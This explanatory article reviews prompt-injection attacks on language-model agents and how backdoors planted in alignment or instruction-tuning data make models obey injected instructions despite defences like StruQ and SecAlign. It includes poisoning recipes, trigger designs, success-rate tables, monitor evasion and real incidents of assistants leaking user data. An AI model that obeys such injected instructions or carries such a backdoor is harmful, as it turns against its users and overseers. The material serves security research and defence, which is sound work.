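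An operator can also monitor the agent's actions. In Ying and colleagues' 15 tests on one system, a monitor that blocked a list of risky actions stopped every attack. On another system, 85% of attacks still succeeded against the same list because the skills described the actions in different words. Extending the list after seeing these failures lowered the success rate to 20%, but that is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar skills.

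A monitor that learns its own rules would adapt faster, but attackers can poison that learning too. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who gets caught on purpose. The defence correctly blocks a real attack, learns too broad a rule from it, and then blocks legitimate work as well.

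## Prompt injection combined with a planted backdoor

An attacker can put instructions in the text a model processes, without having to get a rule into a stored prompt. An assistant that summarises web pages receives the page in the same stream of tokens as the system prompt and the user's request. Markers separate these parts, but how well the model distinguishes them depends on its training. If the page contains an instruction, the model may carry it out. Researchers call this prompt injection.

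Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, use the example of a shop whose model summarises product reviews. An attacker posts a review that orders the model to tell customers not to buy the product, and the "summary" turns into that advice. Let s be the shop's instruction, x the reviews, s′ the attacker's instruction, x′ any data it needs, and z some linking text that makes the model drop its first task. The attack works if

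f(s + x + z + s′ + x′) ≈ f(s′ + x′),

where f is the model's answer and + joins pieces of text. The model then answers as if it had received only the attacker's part.

Hostile text can change a fine-tuned classifier's label, but it can't give the classifier a new task. Developers use models that follow text prompts because one sentence is enough to assign a task, and an attacker can assign one the same way. Such a model can write anything, and an agent can also send emails or make payments.

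### Instructions in web pages and emails

In the earliest prompt injections, users typed the hostile instruction themselves, for example to make an application reveal its system prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The paper compares letting a model read untrusted text to running untrusted code.

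"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications built with GPT-4 for the study. Bing Chat followed instructions hidden from the user in the page open in their browser. An attacker can also send such instructions by email. If the victim's assistant both reads and writes emails, the instructions could make it forward them to other people, much as a computer worm spreads. Other possible aims include stealing data, recommending scam websites and slanting summaries. The demonstrations were individual examples, so they don't show how often such attacks worked.

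Greshake and colleagues also compared injection with backdoors. Injection takes less money and skill, and requires almost no knowledge of the model. But the model may ignore the injected instruction, and developers have since trained models to do so, though a backdoor can restore the attacker's control.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, tested their attack against StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to prioritise the user's request over any instructions in the data. Each training example contains a request and some data with a second instruction hidden in it. StruQ trains the model to answer the user's request. SecAlign uses direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer that answer to one that obeys the hidden instruction.

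Let x be the whole input, y₁ the answer to the real request and y₂ the answer to the hidden instruction. If π is the probability that the model gives to an answer and π₀ is the same probability before this training, SecAlign minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))]),

where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) and β is 0.1. At the start, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. It falls as y₁ becomes more probable and y₂ less so.

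The model learns which instruction to obey from the choice of y₁ and y₂ in the examples, since the formula has no rule about who may give instructions. Swapping the two answers would train it to obey the hidden instruction, with the same loss and software.

### Preferences that teach the wrong order

Shao and colleagues' attack, PoisonedAlign, makes this swap during alignment, the stage in which developers train a model on preferred answers to make it helpful and safe. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* lists alignment among the stages that attackers can poison. PoisonedAlign takes two unrelated questions from an ordinary dataset, joins them as an injection would, and marks the answer to the second as the preferred one. An attacker could publish such examples in a dataset or submit them as a paid labeller. Users of a commercial chatbot could also send it injections and rate highly the answers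 that follow them.

PoisonedAlign has no fixed trigger and makes the model more likely to follow injected instructions in general, including those from other attackers. Shao and colleagues added 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the mixture. They tested every pairing of seven tasks, such as detecting spam, with one task as the real request and another as the injected one. Their strict score, from 0 to 1, is high if the model does the injected task correctly and doesn't do the real one.

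On one of the two datasets, poisoning raised the score from 0.39 to 0.66 for Llama 3 and from 0.22 to 0.54 for Gemma, compared with training on clean data only. The scores for Llama 2 and Falcon rose by about 0.1. Shao and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 and Gemma were more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so routine tests wouldn't reveal the poisoning.

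A looser score, which counts the injected task even if the model also does the real one, rose less, from 0.55 to 0.66 for Llama 3. The clean model therefore often performed both tasks. Much of the poisoning's effect was to make the model skip the real task, so the user gets only the attacker's output.

The paper also tests BEAT, a detector that looks for inputs that change how readily a model refuses harmful requests. Set to flag 5% of harmless inputs, BEAT caught 98% of injections in the style used for the poisoning but only 16% of the plainest kind. It also caught 81% of injections in that first style on an unpoisoned Llama 3, so it was partly detecting the injections rather than the poisoning. When the poison was in supervised fine-tuning data instead of preference data, BEAT caught at most 25%.

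Shao and colleagues didn't test whether StruQ or SecAlign could repair a poisoned model. Either defense probably could to some extent, because its examples directly contradict what the model learned from PoisonedAlign.

### A trigger that overrides the ranking

Chen and colleagues planted a narrower rule that such training doesn't contradict. The attacker can add examples to the data used for instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions) but has no control over the training or over the finished system. Each poisoned example contains two harmless requests, with the trigger around one of them, and an answer to that one alone. Let s be the user's instruction and s′ the injected one. The attacker wants a model that

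- responds to s′ if the trigger surrounds s′
- responds to s otherwise.

The attacker can then put the trigger and any instruction on a web page and wait for someone's assistant to read it.

This attacker can choose the harmful behaviour after training and change it from one victim to the next, whereas earlier backdoors fixed it during training. Li and colleagues describe a contrasting backdoor, virtual prompt injection, which makes a model behave as if it had received a certain instruction whenever a chosen topic comes up. The attacker doesn't have to add any text to the model's input, but can't change the instruction after training.

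The experiments used Llama 3, Qwen2 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tuned each on 100,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned, and then applied StruQ or SecAlign with about 20,000 clean examples. They built four tests:

- In the phishing test, the injected instruction was to output a scam link (500 cases).
- In the advertising test, it was to write an advertisement for a company (500 cases).
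- The general test used simple questions as injections (160 cases).
- In the password test, the model had to reveal a password that its system prompt told it to protect (208 cases).

An attack counted as successful if the result the attacker wanted appeared anywhere in the response. The table compares the backdoor with the best of five ordinary injection methods for each model. Each cell gives the success rates in percent for Qwen2, Mistral and Llama 3, in that order.

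| Test | Defence | Best ordinary injection | Injection with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | StruQ | 25.2 / 7.0 / 39.4 | 100 / 96.4 / 100 |
| Phishing | SecAlign | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0 | 97.8 / 97.8 / 98.2 |
| Advertising | StruQ | 8.6 / 18.0 / 12.6 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Advertising | SecAlign | 1.8 / 1.8 / 1.4 | 100 / 50.0 / 100 |
| General | StruQ | 0.6 / 32.5 / 1.3 | 92.5 / 94.4 / 98.1 |
| General | SecAlign | 0 / 0.6 / 0 | 99.4 / 98.1 / 90.0 |
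| Password | StruQ | 18.3 / 27.4 / 32.2 | 73.6 / 88.9 / 81.7 |
| Password | SecAlign | 9.6 / 55.8 / 11.5 | 60.6 / 63.5 / 59.1 |

SecAlign stopped ordinary phishing injections almost completely, but about 98% of phishing injections containing the trigger succeeded. A developer who tested the model with only ordinary injections would have concluded that it was safe.

The backdoor made less difference in the password test. On Mistral with SecAlign, it succeeded 63.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% for an ordinary injection. It also gave the attacker little advantage on undefended models. In the phishing test without a defence, the best ordinary injection succeeded every time on Qwen2 and Llama 3, so an attacker would have had no reason to plant a backdoor.

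The ordinary injections seem to have been tested on the same poisoned models, without the trigger. If so, the table shows what the trigger adds, but not whether the poisoning also changed how the models respond to ordinary injections, as it did in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

The trigger also hides the attack better. In the general test without defences, models given the strongest kinds of ordinary injection still answered the user's own question in roughly 6% to 30% of cases, which might make the extra text look odd. With the trigger, they did so in less than 1%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by no more than half a point.

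### Why clean ranking data was not enough

The training data for StruQ and SecAlign was clean in these experiments, but the defences still failed. Their examples contain many hidden instructions but never the trigger, so the model can learn to ignore hidden instructions and still obey those that come with the trigger. Kurita and colleagues' rare-word backdoors survived fine-tuning for much the same reason. Anyone who relies on this kind of defence therefore also has to trust the data from every earlier stage of training, which a developer who downloads a tuned model usually can't inspect.

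The backdoor became less reliable with too little poisoned data. On Qwen2 in the phishing test, poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 500 examples, worked about as well as poisoning 2%. With 0.1%, or 100 examples, the success rate dropped to around 70% without a defence and to about 7% after StruQ. Clean training can evidently erase a backdoor the model has only partly learned. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the size of the dataset, so it's unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. In Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments, it was mainly the number.

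Defences against backdoors didn't do much better. Two filters that look for improbable text couldn't separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. A third method, fine-mixing, replaces some of the model's weights with those of the clean pre-trained model and trains the mixture on clean data. It removed the phishing attack from Llama 3 completely, but 71.0% of phishing attacks on Qwen2 and 36.6% of those on Mistral still succeeded. In the advertising test, attack success rates ranged from 50.2% to 92.4%.

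*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes that developers poison 1% of their own instruction-tuning data as a defence. This brought attack success rates close to zero for several types of trigger, including whole sentences and grammatical patterns. The defence might work less well on Chen and colleagues' backdoor, because the response to their trigger varies with the injected instruction.

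Other safety training may still limit what the attacker can do. When the injected instruction was to insult the user, the backdoored Qwen2 complied and the backdoored Llama 3 refused. This was only one example per model, and links and advertisements are less likely to trigger a refusal. Chen and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, so their results are a reason for caution about the method of defence, but they don't measure how vulnerable the leading systems of 2026 are.

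### Ordinary injection in late 2026

Models have become much harder to attack with ordinary injections. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) that fixed injections written in advance had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve defences by adapting each injection to the model's responses, which raised success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.

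The best-known independent test is a recurring public competition run by the company Gray Swan. Its partners include the UK and US governments' AI institutes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Participants try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least some of the time, and the attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is a real risk if the attacker can keep trying, since about 140 attempts would give an even chance of success if attempts were independent.

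Later models did better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the *System Card* (2026) for its September successor, describes further improvement in resistance to indirect injection. Kurakin and colleagues reported attack success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models when tested with attacks collected in the competition.

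They doubted that this meant the problem was solved, so they built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that propose injections, see how the model responds and share what they learn. In each of 100 scenarios, the injection had to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The attacker had up to 320 tries per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 34 scenarios against a copy of itself and in 90 against Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded in 99 against each of three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

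Stronger attacking models were much more successful. Within 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon broke a copy of itself in 13 scenarios, while three weaker Gemini models broke it in none. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, succeeded in about 3% of scenarios. Attackers can use better models as they become available, so a low success rate today may not last.

These numbers overstate the danger to a deployed product in some ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models. The tool calls were mostly harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading, so the target model had fewer signs of an attack to detect. They chose harmless actions to test whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source, not whether it recognises a crime, and they point out that an attacker can combine harmless steps into something harmful. Listing files,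 encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine, but together they amount to ransomware. In a smaller test with Google's outside protections on, a version of their method still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 25 tries per scenario.

The clearest cases outside the laboratory are researchers' demonstrations on products in public use. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how Rony Utevsky, of the security company Adversa, used a web page to make the Grok assistant send a user's chats and other personal data to an outside address. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. The attack still worked in August, although Grok's makers had known about it since June. In the same week, another attack made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts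 four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also developing tools for these attacks.

None of these attacks needed a backdoor. That may explain why the combined attack has so far appeared only in the laboratory, since poisoning a training set is a lot of work when a well-written web page is enough. As models get better at ignoring ordinary injections, a backdoor becomes more useful to an attacker. Participants in the competitions would probably not find one, because they would have to guess the trigger.

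Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence instead of relying on the model's training alone. Some, such as a design called CaMeL, use ordinary security rules to limit what an agent may do. These limits should help whatever the trigger is, but they help less if the harm is in the answer itself, such as a scam link that the user clicks. The same applies to the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pre-training.
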